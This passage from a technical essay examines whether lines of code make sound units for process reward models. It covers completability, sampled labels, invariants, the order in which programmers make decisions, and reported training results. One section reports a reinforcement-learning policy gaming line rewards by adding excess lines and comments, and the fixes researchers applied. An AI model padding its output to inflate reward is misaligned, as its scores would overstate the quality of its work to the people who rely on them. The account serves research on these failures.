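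If a prefix is completable, so is every shorter prefix of it. Let *q* = *pr*, where *p* is the shorter prefix and *r* is the lines that follow it. If *q* is completable, then some *c* makes *prc* a correct program. But *rc* is a continuation of *p*, so *p* is completable too. Adding lines to a prefix that isn't completable therefore never makes it completable. In any incorrect program, the prefixes are completable up to some line and not completable from that line on, which seems to define the first bad line exactly.

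Unfortunately, completability usually survives long after a mistake. If line 2 were `lo, hi = 17, "banana"`, line 3 could simply set both variables again. Later code can overwrite or ignore almost anything, then solve the whole problem from the beginning. To prevent this, the prefix must do something irreversible on at least one input that the specification covers. It might return a wrong value, print a wrong output, crash, or enter an endless loop. It might also destroy an input that the rest of the program needs, for example with `a = []`, or use up a time limit. (In Python even a wrong return isn't final if the text can continue past the end of the function, because a second function with the same name replaces the first. The argument here assumes that the continuation stops at the end of the function.)

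In the broken search that returns 2, the loop always ends without crashing, so a new, correct search could follow it. The program therefore stays completable through line 8, which makes line 9, `return lo`, the first bad line.

In the program that crashes, the first bad line depends on whether the tests include an empty array. If they do, the first bad line is line 5. Both `lo` and `hi` start at 0, so the closed loop begins and line 5 reads `a[0]`, which doesn't exist, and no later code can prevent that. If the tests don't include an empty array, the first bad line is line 9, because a continuation after line 8 could still add `if lo == len(a): break` inside the loop.

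Lines 5 and 9 are the same in all four programs. So even a perfect oracle for completability would approve lines 2 and 3, where the mismatch arises, and reject a line that most programmers would leave alone. It would correctly identify the line after which the program can no longer be completed correctly, which is different from identifying the mistake.

Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) reach a similar view in their study of code completion, *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*. They write that only a complete program can be buggy, so they speak only of a "potential bug" in a prefix. Given a reference prefix and a continuation that together meet the specification, they define a potential bug as a small edit to the prefix that makes that continuation fail. The edited prefix may still work with a different continuation.

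To test models on such prefixes, they changed one operator in correct solutions to short Python problems, for example turning `+` into `-`, and cut each solution somewhere after the change, which produced 1,896 prefixes. Some of the models' continuations succeeded by bypassing the altered code, and others by adapting to it. In one case, where `!=` had become `==`, a model reorganized the loop around the reversed condition and produced a correct program.

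Such successes were rare. One model with 2 billion parameters had a pass@1 of 54.9% on the original prefixes, 3.1% on the altered ones, and 9.3% with no code at all. In the most common failure, the model wrote its usual continuation as if the operator hadn't changed. These models are very small by current standards, and a strong model today would presumably recover far more often. But even when some continuation would make the program correct, a given model may still rarely write it.

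### What a sampled label measures

The same notation gives a formula for value. If π(*c* | *p*) is the probability that the policy π writes the continuation *c* after the prefix *p*, then

*v*(*p*) = the sum of π(*c* | *p*) over every *c* for which *pc* meets the specification.

If a prefix has a value above zero, the policy has some chance of writing a continuation that works, so the prefix is completable. But a completable prefix can have a tiny value if the policy rarely writes a working continuation.

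For hard labels, the earlier calculation with eight completions extends to any number *K*. If the labeller draws them independently, all of them fail with probability (1 − *v*)^*K*, so

the chance of a positive label = 1 − (1 − *v*)^*K*.

With *K* = 20, the number that Dai and colleagues use, the chance of a positive label is about 18% for a value of 0.01, 64% for 0.05 and 99% for 0.2. All three prefixes are completable, so any negative label would be wrong about completability. At a value of 0.05, two independent labellings of the same prefix would also disagree about 46% of the time.

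*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) raises the same concern about soft labels. The share of successful completions is only an estimate, and sampling again could give a different count. The paper therefore recommends treating the label during training as a count of successes in a number of trials, so that a few lucky completions aren't treated as an exact probability. This is sensible, but it addresses only sampling noise.

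More completions would reduce the noise, but the label still would not measure whether the line is correct. As *K* grows, a hard label becomes positive for every prefix with a value above zero, so it approaches completability, which nearly every prefix satisfies. With 20 completions, a positive and a negative label are equally likely at a value of about 3.4%, so the label roughly tests whether the policy succeeds more often than once in 30 attempts. That threshold is not based on correctness. A soft label approaches the value itself, which depends as much on the policy as on the code.

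### The same line under two policies

Suppose one policy follows line 2 with the half-open loop 99% of the time and the closed loop 1% of the time, whatever line 2 contains. A second policy does the reverse. Neither makes any other mistakes. If line 2 is `lo, hi = 0, len(a)`, its value is 0.99 under the half-open policy and 0.01 under the closed one. With 20 completions each, the half-open policy is practically certain to label the line positive, while the closed policy labels it negative 82% of the time. If line 2 uses `len(a) - 1` instead, the labels swap.

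Most capable models would write the loop to match line 2. Both versions of the line would then have a value near 1 and get positive labels, which is reasonable but gives a learner no information about either starting value. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) describes both extremes in mathematics. A very capable completing policy succeeds from good and bad steps alike, while a very weak one fails from both. Only a policy of intermediate ability gives labels that separate steps, and those labels partly reflect the policy's habits.

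Setlur and colleagues don't consider the dependence on a policy a defect, because they think process rewards exist to produce more correct final results, and a model may need to write trivial or even incorrect steps to reach a correct one. They reward each step by its advantage, the value after the step minus the value before it, measured under a second policy chosen to complement the one being trained. On mathematics problems, searching with these rewards was more than 8% more accurate than ranking complete solutions with an outcome reward model. In reinforcement learning, the rewards made training five to six times more sample-efficient than outcome rewards alone.

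This is a good defence of sampled labels as a training signal. A policy that nearly always writes the half-open loop is more likely to produce a correct program if it starts from `len(a)`, and a negative label on `len(a) - 1` would train it to be consistent. But the label then measures whether the line suits a particular policy, not whether it is correct, so a PRM trained on those labels could penalize correct programs from a model that usually writes the loop differently.

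In mathematics, researchers can measure how far sampled labels differ from human judgements of correctness. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) distinguish a PRM, which should judge the current step, from a value model, which predicts future success. They found that training on sampled labels in effect produces a value model. A PRM trained on 860,000 solutions with sampled labels reached an average F1 score of 40.1 at finding the first error in *ProcessBench*, while one trained on 264,000 examples with human labels reached 56.5. (F1 here balances accuracy on solutions with an error against accuracy on solutions without one.) The sampled labels and a judging model agreed on the location of the error in about 40% of the solutions, and the team kept only those.

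A better completing model doesn't reliably close the gap. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels from seven completing models with human labels from PRM800K. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 67%, and a general model with 32 billion parameters did slightly worse than a mathematics model with 1.5 billion.

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that weak completing models tend to place the first error too early, while self-correction places it too late. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) adds that reasoning models make the late placement worse.

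All these comparisons require judging a step independently of what comes next. "7 × 8 = 54" is wrong whether or not the model later corrects it. But `hi = len(a) - 1` is correct or incorrect only relative to the code that follows, so a prediction of future success isn't a poor substitute for some correctness the line has on its own.

### Searching for the first bad line

Sampling completions after every line takes a lot of compute, so *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* introduced a binary search for the point where completions stop succeeding. It samples completions from the middle of a solution. If any succeeds, the search continues in the second half, and otherwise in the first. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the solution's length. Dai and colleagues apply the same method to lines of code, labeling every line before the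 point they find +1 and every line from that point on −1.

This would be exact for completability, which can be lost only once. The original description accordingly assumes no false positives or false negatives. But sampled labels reflect value, which can rise again. The value of a prefix is the average of the values after each possible next line, weighted by the probability that the policy writes that line. So unless every possible next line leaves the value unchanged, at least one raises it. In the example in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, the estimates rise from 0.25 to 0.5 before they fall to 0.

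This can mislabel correct lines on hard problems. Suppose a policy has written a correct program of nine lines, but would succeed only 2% of the time if it started again from line 5. The search begins at line 5, and the probability that all 20 completions fail is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If they do, the search looks only at lines 1 to 4, and lines 5 to 9 all get −1.

After line 8, only the return statement is missing, so the policy might succeed nearly every time. One success there would prove that the prefix ending at line 5 could be completed too, but the search never samples from line 8. The published algorithm also doesn't check whether the finished program passes its tests. So a rare correct solution to a hard problem may get negative labels on more than half its lines, even though it is about the best training example a policy can produce.

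Other methods impose the order directly on labels. *GenPRM* (2025) sets every score after the first zero to zero, although it reports that many steps with scores above zero are incorrect. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) follows Uesato and colleagues in counting every step after the first error as incorrect. Zhang and colleagues instead discard the steps after the first zero. All three rules are defensible for a calculation. In a program, marking everything after the first error as incorrect would often mislabel a `return lo` that needs no change.

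### Attaching an invariant to a line

However, the comparison between `hi = len(a) - 1` and "7 × 8 = 54" may be unfair, because the first is a bare instruction and the second is a complete statement. A labeller can check a line once someone states what should be true at that point in the program, as with the faulty `<=` earlier. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) traces this idea to articles by Alan Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and Hoare in 1969.

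Hoare writes *P* {*Q*} *R* to mean that if *P* is true before the program *Q* runs, then *R* will be true when it finishes. This is now called a Hoare triple. The rule for assignment works backwards from the statement that should be true afterwards. Replacing the variable in that statement with the expression assigned to it gives what must be true before the assignment.

In the half-open search, the invariant requires every element from `hi` onwards to be at least *x*. If line 2 sets `hi` to `len(a) - 1`, the rule replaces `hi` with `len(a) - 1` in the invariant, so the last element must be at least *x* before the line runs. The specification doesn't guarantee this, and it is false when `a` is [1, 3, 5] and *x* is 7. A labeller can therefore mark line 2 wrong before anyone has written the loop. If line 2 sets `hi` to `len(a)` instead, there are no elements from that index onwards, so the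 requirement is met.

The closed search has a different invariant. Every element after `hi` must be at least *x*, and `hi` must be at most `len(a) - 1` so that the loop never reads past the end. Starting `hi` at `len(a) - 1` satisfies both conditions, but starting it at `len(a)` violates the second. Once the programmer has stated an invariant, line 2 is right or wrong by itself.

The same rule applies to line 8. In the half-open loop, `hi = mid` requires every element from `mid` onwards to be at least *x*. This is true because the comparison on line 5 has just shown that the element at `mid` isn't smaller than *x*, and the array is in ascending order. `hi = mid - 1` would also require the element before `mid` to be at least *x*, but the program hasn't examined that element. Under Hoare's rule for loops, if each pass preserves the invariant, it is still true when the loop ends, and the loop's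 condition is false. A labeller can therefore use one invariant for a whole loop instead of a new one for every line.

In the 1970s Edsger Dijkstra developed this backward reasoning into a calculus of weakest preconditions. The weakest precondition of an instruction is the least demanding condition that guarantees the instruction will finish and the desired result will hold afterwards. A line is correct if what the programmer knows at that point implies the line's weakest precondition.

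Proof isn't the only way to use an invariant. After line 2, a programmer could add

```
assert all(v >= x for v in a[hi:])
```

which stops the program if any element from `hi` onwards is smaller than *x*. If line 2 starts from `len(a) - 1`, this fails for [1, 3, 5] and 7 with only two lines of the program written.

So a line of code can carry a meaningful label when a suitable assertion accompanies it. The label is fixed when the line is written and doesn't depend on any policy. However, the labeller judges the line together with the assertion, which contains what the labeller would otherwise have needed to learn from the later code.

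Somebody has to supply that assertion. Hoare demonstrates the method on a program that divides by repeated subtraction, using four assignments and a loop. The proof takes twelve lines and two lemmas, and it doesn't show that the loop ends. Hoare calls it "excessively tedious". Computers can now do the substitutions and check the results, so the tedium matters much less than it did in 1969.

Choosing the invariant is harder to delegate. It must be true at the start, stay true after every pass, and be strong enough at the end to imply the specified result. "`lo` is never negative" is true throughout all four programs, so it can't distinguish them. The invariant also has to come from the program's purpose, because one inferred from the code alone can be misleading. With `<=` on line 5, the half-open search preserves the invariant that every element before `lo` is at most *x*, but the specification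 requires a different search. A model that inferred this invariant from its own program would find nothing wrong.

Even a suitable invariant doesn't make the repair unique. If a programmer writes an invariant for a half-open interval above a loop that uses a closed one, changing either the invariant or the loop can remove the conflict. Ayad and colleagues observe that a judgement about a faulty part is only as good as the assumption about what its designer intended. An invariant at least states that assumption in writing, so a reader can compare it with the specification.

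In the binary search, the assumption is about whether the interval is half-open or closed. A programmer who writes `len(a)` on line 2 has usually made that choice already, but it isn't written there, and lines 3 and 8 each show only part of it.

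## The order of the text and the order of the reasoning

The choice of interval is one decision that affects three lines, and a programmer usually makes it before writing any of them. This suggests another argument against labeling lines:

1. A step label should attach to a decision, because that is what training can change.
2. People who write programs, and perhaps models too, often make their decisions in a different order from the lines.
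3. So labels on successive lines often fall in the wrong places.

For example, `import heapq` gives a Python program access to a priority queue, a data structure that returns its smallest item first. At the top of a program that finds the cheapest route through a road network, this line usually means that the writer has already chosen Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, which can give wrong answers if some of the costs are negative. The choice of algorithm would then be a mistake, but nobody would mark `import heapq` as the error, since a program can import a module and never use it. The lines that carry out the algorithm come later, and each may correctly implement its part of an algorithm that doesn't suit the problem.

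A difference in order alone doesn't quite show that lines are not natural reasoning steps. If every line held one decision, a labeller could judge the lines in any order and still put each label in the right place. But sampled labels and process reward models use prefixes, which always consist of the first lines of the text. If a programmer thought of the loop first and chose the starting value to fit it, a prefix that ends at line 2 contains the starting value without the loop that explains it. So the argument needs evidence that programmers make decisions in a different order from the lines, and that these decisions spread over several lines or come before all of them.

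### How people write programs

Around 1970, advocates of structured programming began to teach stepwise refinement. The programmer first describes the whole task in a few large steps, then replaces each step with smaller ones until everything is in the programming language. A well-known teaching example from 1971 places eight queens on a chessboard so that none can attack another. An early version consists of little more than trying a column, putting a queen on a safe square if there is one and going on to the next column, and otherwise going back. None of these steps is code yet. Each refinement involves new decisions, and students were taught to be ready to revoke earlier ones, if necessary all the way back to the first.

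*Literate Programming* (Knuth, 1984) describes a tool built around this way of working. A programmer using Knuth's WEB system writes numbered sections of explanation and code in whatever order suits a human reader, and a program called TANGLE rearranges the code into the order a Pascal compiler requires. The main example, which follows an earlier one by Dijkstra, prints the first thousand prime numbers. In section 3, Knuth decides to keep the primes in a table and to separate computing them from printing them. In section 4, he decides that the table will list the primes themselves rather than a true-or-false entry for every number. The next six sections deal with printing, which happens last when the program runs. Knuth doesn't explain what a prime number is until section 13.

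Pascal requires constants to be declared before variables, so TANGLE gathers variable declarations from seven sections into one block near the top. Just above them is the constant `ord_max = 30`, which limits how many primes the program prepares as trial divisors. The choice of 30 makes sense only after reading in section 17 that every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root. The 30th prime is 113, and 113² is 12,769, which is greater than the thousandth prime, 7,919. Someone labeling the Pascal text from the top would reach `ord_max = 30` long before the code needed to understand it.

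Knuth reports that a second draft of a program usually covers things in almost the same order as the first, and believes that readers understand a program best in roughly the order in which its author wrote it. This is one exceptional programmer's testimony, and Knuth jokingly tells readers to discount it. A published explanation may also be tidier than the thinking behind it. Pascal's rule about declarations doesn't depend on Knuth's habits, though. A programmer often finds it natural to introduce a variable along with the loop that uses it, but Pascal requires it to be declared elsewhere. Green (1989), in *Cognitive Dimensions of Notations*, makes the more general point that features of a notation determine whether people can follow their preferred strategy at all.

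In a 1989 study, Rist analyzed records of novices writing programs, looking at "plans", standard pieces of code that each achieve one goal. When the novices had to create a plan, they started from its central part, the focus, and worked backwards. In a program that adds up numbers, for example, the focus might be `total = total + n`. The line `total = 0` has to come before the loop, but it is needed only because of the addition. When the novices already remembered a plan, they wrote it forwards, in the order of the finished text. So they wrote the lines in order mainly when they had little left to decide. An expert presumably also has to create a plan when a problem is hard enough that no remembered plan fits it.

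A 1987 model by Green, Bellamy and Parker offers a general reason why people don't write code from the first line to the last. In the model, as described in *Restricting Manipulations Within a Device Space* (Davies, 1992), programmers move fragments from their heads to the screen when they finish them or when their working memory is full. They leave gaps to fill in later and often have to reread their own code to recover the plan behind it. But the model doesn't account for differences in skill. Davies had found earlier that experts jump between the parts of a program more than novices do, although one might expect experts to work out more of it in their heads first. Davies's explanation is that experts have learned to store unfinished pieces on the screen.

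To see how much experts depend on this, Davies asked ten professional programmers and ten second-year students to write a small program for bank transactions. The study compared a normal editor with one that didn't let programmers go back to a line after pressing the return key. The experts left an average of about 4 errors with the normal editor and 15 with the restricted one. The students' errors hardly changed, so the experts did worse than the students with the restricted editor. The experts' extra errors were mostly in control flow and in the connections between parts of the program, such as an initialization placed inside a loop.

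The restricted editor also prevented ordinary corrections, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of writing in order, and the sample was small, with twenty people working for 15 minutes each. Still, the experts seem to have lost track of how lines depended on each other. Typing slips don't explain the increase, because the experts made fewer of them with the restricted editor. A language model that writes a program from top to bottom without preparation works under the same restriction, though the restriction may not affect it in the same way.

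### Cutting at uncertain tokens

Process supervision labels models' work, so evidence from models' output is more relevant than evidence from people. *AdaptiveStep* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's token probabilities, rather than line breaks, to locate its decisions. The method samples 30 solutions per problem and records the probability the model assigned to each token it wrote. It then sets a threshold that 2% of the tokens fall below, and ends a step at each of those tokens. Each label therefore comes just after an uncertain choice. It is a hard label based on eight completions.

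The binary search shows why this could work better than labeling lines. Suppose a model is equally likely to write the half-open and the closed version. Line 2 begins with `lo, hi = 0, len(a)` in both, but only the closed version continues with `- 1`, so each option has a probability of about 0.5 at that point. A competent model then writes the matching comparison on line 3 and the matching update on line 8 with near certainty. AdaptiveStep could cut once, at the decision, while line labels would treat the decision and its two consequences alike.

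Liu and colleagues tested this on solutions to short programming exercises from LeetCode. The solutions averaged 14.4 lines, and AdaptiveStep divided them into 5.69 steps on average. Comments made up 19% of the tokens but contained 80% of the uncertain ones. Because the threshold marked 2% of all tokens as uncertain, about 8% of comment tokens were uncertain, compared with about 0.5% of code tokens. Of the comments the team examined, 91% were plans for the lines that followed, and 9% were explanations of the lines before. Within the code, logical operators and the keywords that open loops, branches and blocks were uncertain more often than average.

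This model often seems to settle what to do in a comment and then write the code with little hesitation, which is close to what the argument about order predicts. A labeller concentrating on executable lines could easily skip the comment.

However, low confidence is only a proxy for a decision. A model may be unsure whether to begin a comment with "find" or "locate", even though either word would do. English has many more ways to say the same thing than Python does, so some of the 80% probably reflects uncertainty about wording. The proxy also misses decisions that a model makes confidently. If a model writes the half-open search 99% of the time, there will rarely be a cut at `len(a)`, even in a program where the closed interval would have been better.

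The number of steps depends on the threshold, so it doesn't measure how many decisions the programs contain either. Liu and colleagues chose a 2% threshold because of a claim by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman about the share of human thinking that is deep. A 4% threshold would have produced roughly twice as many cuts.

AdaptiveStep also trained a PRM on these steps and used it for best-of-N selection, scoring each candidate program by its lowest step score. The PRM selected better programs than an outcome reward model trained on the same data with a label only at the end of each program, and it held up better as N grew. But the experiment didn't include a PRM trained on lines of code, so it can't show that cutting at uncertain tokens is better than cutting at line breaks.

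Some other results suggest that the exact position of the cuts may not matter much. On 175 held-out LeetCode problems, the policy solved 46 with a single answer and 66 when the PRM selected from 64 candidates. Selecting with a PRM from the same project that was trained only on mathematics solved 60, so most of the gain didn't require any labels on code. Liu and colleagues think that training on mathematics and code together can help because comments outline the next steps much as mathematical prose does. When they used the PRM while the policy was writing an answer, to choose among likely tokens wherever the policy was unsure, it solved 49 problems, three more than without the PRM.

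In mathematics, Liu and colleagues also tested two of their PRMs by scoring solutions at five random positions instead of at uncertain tokens. Accuracy fell from 90.45% to 90.22% for one PRM and rose from 85.82% to 86.96% for the other. Both PRMs had been trained on labels at uncertain tokens, so the test provides little evidence about where training labels should go. But it's a reason to be careful about attributing the results to where the solutions were cut, and nobody seems to have run the same test on code.

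### Models that can write in any order

If decisions come in a different order from the lines, a model that can choose its own order, such as a diffusion language model, might reveal it. *Self-Decomposing Diffusion for Code Generation* (2026) describes the masked variety, which starts from a row of blank positions. The model predicts a token for every blank, and the decoder keeps some of these predictions, which can be anywhere in the program. The process repeats until no blanks remain.

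Keeping several tokens at once is accurate only if they are nearly independent, given the text already there. Suppose again that a model has no preference between the two versions of the binary search. If the decoder fills in the end of line 2 and the comparison on line 3 in the same pass, it draws each from its own 50:50 distribution. Half of the drafts will then combine a starting value from one version with a comparison from the other. To avoid this, the decoder has to fill in one of them first, no matter which, and let the model adjust its prediction for the other.

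In practice, diffusion language models mostly write from left to right. *A Survey on Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that the order becomes more flexible in DiffuCoder, a 7-billion-parameter code model, at higher sampling temperatures, which give less likely tokens more of a chance. In *From Interface to Inference*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested DiffuCoder and two related models at a low temperature, using the common rule of keeping the most confident predictions first.

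They also made each model write 32 programs per problem strictly from left to right, and compared the syntax trees of the two sets. For most programs written using the confidence rule, one of the left-to-right programs had a similar structure. Programs written in random order were less similar to the left-to-right ones, even among programs that passed their tests. So the problems had correct solutions with other structures, but models using the confidence rule tended not to write them.

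Earlier work attributed this to the training data, which might have a natural order that the models recover. Kim and colleagues think there is a deeper cause, which they call positional uncertainty. A function may clearly need a `return False` while it is still unclear whether the line belongs inside a loop, inside a branch or after the loop. They measure this uncertainty by adding up a token's probability over all the blank positions and calculating the largest share of that total at any single position.

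For example, suppose `return` has a probability of 0.3 at each of three positions. Its total is 0.9, but each position holds only a third of that. A bracket with a probability of 0.95 at one position will come first, although it matters much less to the program. In the experiments, many tokens with a high total were spread out like this and stayed blank, while the tokens that the decoder kept had lower totals but a clearer position.

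This result seems the most relevant to step labels. A model can determine what a program needs without determining where to put it, but a line of code fixes both at once. If a `return False` is inside a loop when it should come after it, a negative label on that line doesn't show whether the statement itself is wrong or only its placement.

Kim and colleagues then changed the models so that position mattered less. One of the changed models, FlexMDM, can insert blanks between tokens it has already written, so an early token can still move. It went back and forth between unfinished parts of the program much more than the model it was built from. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, it did better than that model with 16 attempts per problem but worse with 4 (78.7% against 81.3%), so the new order wasn't a clear improvement.

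Another, much smaller model fills in whole segments, such as lines of code. Kim and colleagues tested it on grade-school math problems, which it solved by writing short Python programs. Filling in the highest-confidence segment first worked more than 6% better than going from left to right or in random order. The segments were the same in all three cases and only the order differed, so a line might be a reasonable unit to write even if text order is a poor order to write lines in.

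*Stable-DiffCoder* (2026) reports that a diffusion model beat Seed-Coder, a left-to-right model of the same size, on nearly every measure. The paper motivates diffusion by noting that developers fill in missing parts and revise earlier code in light of later code. But diffusion training also shows the model many partly masked versions of each program, which could help even if the model ended up writing from left to right, so the result is only weak evidence about the order of decisions.

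### Does a left-to-right model reason in text order?

Most language models generate text from left to right, so each token depends on the problem and earlier tokens but not on later ones. A defender of line labels could therefore argue that, for these models, the order of the text is the order of the reasoning, and that it doesn't matter whether Knuth or Rist's novices would have started somewhere else.

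This is a good objection to drawing conclusions about language models directly from human programmers, and sometimes it is also right about the labels. A model could solve the search problem by starting with `from bisect import bisect_left` and calling that function. Using Python's `bisect_right` instead, which finds the first element greater than *x*, would be the same mistake as the faulty `<=`. If the model writes the import without any preparation, it chooses between the two functions when it writes `left` or `right` on the program's first line, so a label on that line would be in the right place.

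But the objection shows only that a model produces its tokens in text order, not that its decisions end at line breaks or that it makes them while writing the program. Many models now reason at length before they write any code. They produce this reasoning from left to right too, but the program comes only at the end. By the time such a model writes `def`, it may have compared the two kinds of interval, chosen one, traced an example and corrected a mistake, in which case writing lines 2, 3 and 8 is mostly copying.

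Setlur and colleagues measure a step's credit by its advantage, the value after the step minus the value before it. Over a whole solution, the advantages add up to the final result (1 for success, 0 for failure) minus the value at the start, because every value in between is added once and subtracted once.

Suppose a policy solves a problem 40% of the time. In one attempt, it reasons well, and the value just before the first line of code is 0.95. The program passes, so the reasoning gets a credit of 0.55 and the lines of code share the remaining 0.05. In another attempt, the reasoning settles on an unsuitable algorithm, and the value drops to 0.02. The program fails, so the reasoning gets −0.38 and the lines share −0.02. A PRM that scores only the lines of code would leave out the reasoning, where nearly all of the drop in value occurred.

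These numbers assume that the reasoning settles nearly everything, but it doesn't always. A model can still write `<=` where its reasoning used `<`, and a long program contains many details that no plan includes. The uncertain tokens that Liu and colleagues found at loops and branches suggest that some decisions remain in the code. The comments in *AdaptiveStep* are only indirect evidence of how many remain when a model has reasoned for several pages. But if even a model that plans in short comments makes many of its choices in them, the alternative is to score the written plan as well as the program that follows from it.

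## What training on line labels has achieved

Several groups have scored programs line by line, and in most of their experiments the models then wrote or selected better programs. An engineer could therefore accept all these objections to lines and still argue for training on them. This is a serious argument, because people use process supervision to improve models, and a unit that does so is useful even if it isn't a step of reasoning.

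But the argument depends on why the scores help. They might show which lines are good steps, or they might estimate how likely the partial program is to end up correct. In the second case, the end of a line is just a convenient place to take the estimate.

### Selecting programs by line scores

*Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* calls its use of sampled labels model-induced process supervision, or MiPS. Google's model PaLM 2-S wrote 32 programs for each of 384 MBPP problems, then completed every prefix of each program 32 times. Wang and colleagues trained a PRM on the resulting labels and used it to select programs for 500 other problems. When they ranked each program by its highest line score, the PRM beat an outcome reward model by 0.92 percentage points. The same method gained 4.16 points on the MATH problems.

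Wang and colleagues also tried summing the scores of several lines, after converting each score *p* to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Without selection, 41.7% of the programs were correct. Selecting with the outcome reward model raised this to 56.8%. Summing the scores of all the lines gave 54.2%, while summing only the last three gave 57.8%, so including the early lines made the selection worse. They think this is because it is hard to predict from the beginning of a solution whether it will succeed, which makes the early labels noisy.

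The last line's score judges the complete program, as an outcome reward model does. Wang and colleagues found that selecting programs by this score still worked better than using the outcome reward model, even though they had trained the outcome model on extra programs. They suggest that unfinished solutions are more varied training examples and help the model generalize. If that is right, some of the benefit comes from training on unfinished solutions, and a user could get it without using the scores of earlier lines.

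### Rewards at the end of every line

Dai and colleagues tested line scores in reinforcement learning on about 30,000 programming problems with unit tests. Their baseline used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that trains a second network alongside the policy. This network, the value function, predicts the reward the policy will eventually get from the current prefix. PPO then reinforces choices that turn out better than predicted and discourages those that turn out worse.

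The team first trained a policy on test results alone and saved copies of it at four points. Each copy wrote programs, which the team labeled with the binary search described earlier. The team then trained a PRM on these labels and restarted the reinforcement learning, using the PRM in two ways. The first added the PRM's score to the reward at the end of each line, with a weight of 0.25 if the program failed its tests and 0.025 if it passed. The second used the PRM as the starting point for the value function and gave the policy no extra reward for any line.

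The table shows pass@1 on LiveCodeBench, a set of 612 recent programming problems, for the public model Qwen2.5-7B and for Doubao-Lite, a ByteDance model of similar size.

| Use of the PRM | Qwen2.5-7B | Doubao-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 28.2 |
| Line rewards only | 28.5 | 28.9 |
| Starting the value function only | 29.6 | 28.2 |
| Both | 30.1 | 29.8 |

Using the PRM only to initialize the value function accounted for 2.1 of Qwen2.5-7B's 2.6-point gain. The same use did not improve Doubao-Lite on LiveCodeBench, but it raised the model's HumanEval score from 65.1 to 69.8, almost as high as line rewards did (70.0). These results are too limited to rank the two uses, because one point on LiveCodeBench is only about six problems and the paper gives a single figure for each condition. The overall gain is more convincing, because using the PRM in both ways improved both models on all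 three benchmarks.

It isn't clear how much of the gain came from the line labels, though. The PRM started as the value function from the first training run and was then trained on the labels. None of the four conditions reuses that value function without the labels, so what it had already learned in the first run could explain part of the improvement.

The choice of training data also strongly affected the results. The best PRM was trained only on programs that failed their tests but had at least one prefix that the policy could complete correctly. With a PRM trained on all the labeled programs, Doubao-Lite scored 26.9 on LiveCodeBench, lower than its score without a PRM. When every attempt at a problem passes or every attempt fails, the labels mostly reflect the problem's difficulty, and Dai and colleagues say that the PRM then learns little beyond memorization.

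The PRM consistently helped only when responses were longer than about 100 tokens. For shorter responses, it made no difference or was slightly harmful. One would expect this if the PRM helps by predicting the final result early, since a short program is soon tested anyway.

One example from the paper shows that a correct line can get a negative label. The problem asks for the shortest string that doesn't occur in any of a list of forbidden passwords. The binary search marked a helper function as correct, then gave −1 to every line from `def generate_strong_password():` onwards. A correct body could have followed that header, but the policy failed to write one. The trained PRM gave the header +0.87 and the next line +0.93, and its scores turned negative only further down, where the program starts testing candidate passwords. Averaging over many noisy labels seems to have produced a more sensible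 score than the header's own label.

Line endings are hard to identify because Qwen2.5-7B often stores a newline in the same token as the characters before it, such as a closing bracket and a colon. Dai and colleagues therefore gave rewards only at the 50 most frequent tokens containing a newline. The model improved even though lines ending in rarer tokens got no reward.

### How extra lines earned extra reward

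When every line was rewarded, the policy exploited this by writing excess lines, so Dai and colleagues divided each line's score by the number of lines. Suppose a wrong program has twelve lines and the PRM mistakenly gives each of them 0.9. With a weight of 0.25 and no division, the lines earn 0.25 × 12 × 0.9 = 2.7, while passing all the tests earns only 1. With the division, they earn 0.225 in total, however long the program is.

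After this change, the total depended on the average line score. The policy could raise that average by adding comments, which are easier to write than correct code. For example, if a program has four lines at +0.9 followed by four at −0.7, its average is 0.1. Adding eight comments after the fourth line, each also scoring +0.9, would raise the average to 0.5. Dai and colleagues responded by labeling comments 0 in the PRM's training data. If the PRM learns to score comments 0, adding the eight comments would instead lower the average from 0.1 to 0.05.

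Under this second repair, padding can still raise a program's average if that average is negative, because adding eight comments labeled 0 to an eight-line program would halve a penalty of −0.4. The zero label also stops the policy from collecting rewards for empty comments, but it gives no feedback on a comment's content. Many comments are plans for the code below them, as in the *AdaptiveStep* experiments, and good and bad plans now get the same label.

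Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem in *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios*. They trained models to fill in one missing line, with a reward for similarity to the original. Extra lines could earn undeserved rewards, so they added a separate reward for answers exactly one line long. That works only when the right number of lines is known in advance.

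The exploit is easier to understand if the score is an estimate of value, which measures how good the program's prospects are after a line, not what the line contributed. Adding up the scores from every line rewards the policy repeatedly for the same good prospects. If the reward were instead each line's advantage, the change in value it produces, a comment that changed nothing would add no reward. The policy could still exploit the PRM's errors, but writing more lines would not in itself increase the reward.

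### Labels from rewriting a line

Ye and colleagues get their labels by having a teacher model rewrite one line of a correct program at a time, then running the tests. The teacher either changes what the line does (mutation) or rewords it while keeping its function (refactoring). The training set had 3,469 positive and 2,674 negative examples.

These labels are easy to interpret alongside the rest of the program, but the team hides all later lines when it trains the PRM. If the correct program is the half-open binary search from earlier and the teacher changes line 2 to start from `len(a) - 1`, the program fails any test where every element is too small, so the label is negative. But the PRM receives only the first two lines, which also begin a correct closed search. It would learn to penalize a valid beginning because the rest of the original program used the other interval.

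The trained PRM classified 76% of the test examples correctly. It was right on 84% of the positive examples but only 65% of the negative ones. Some of these errors may be unavoidable if the label depends on hidden code.

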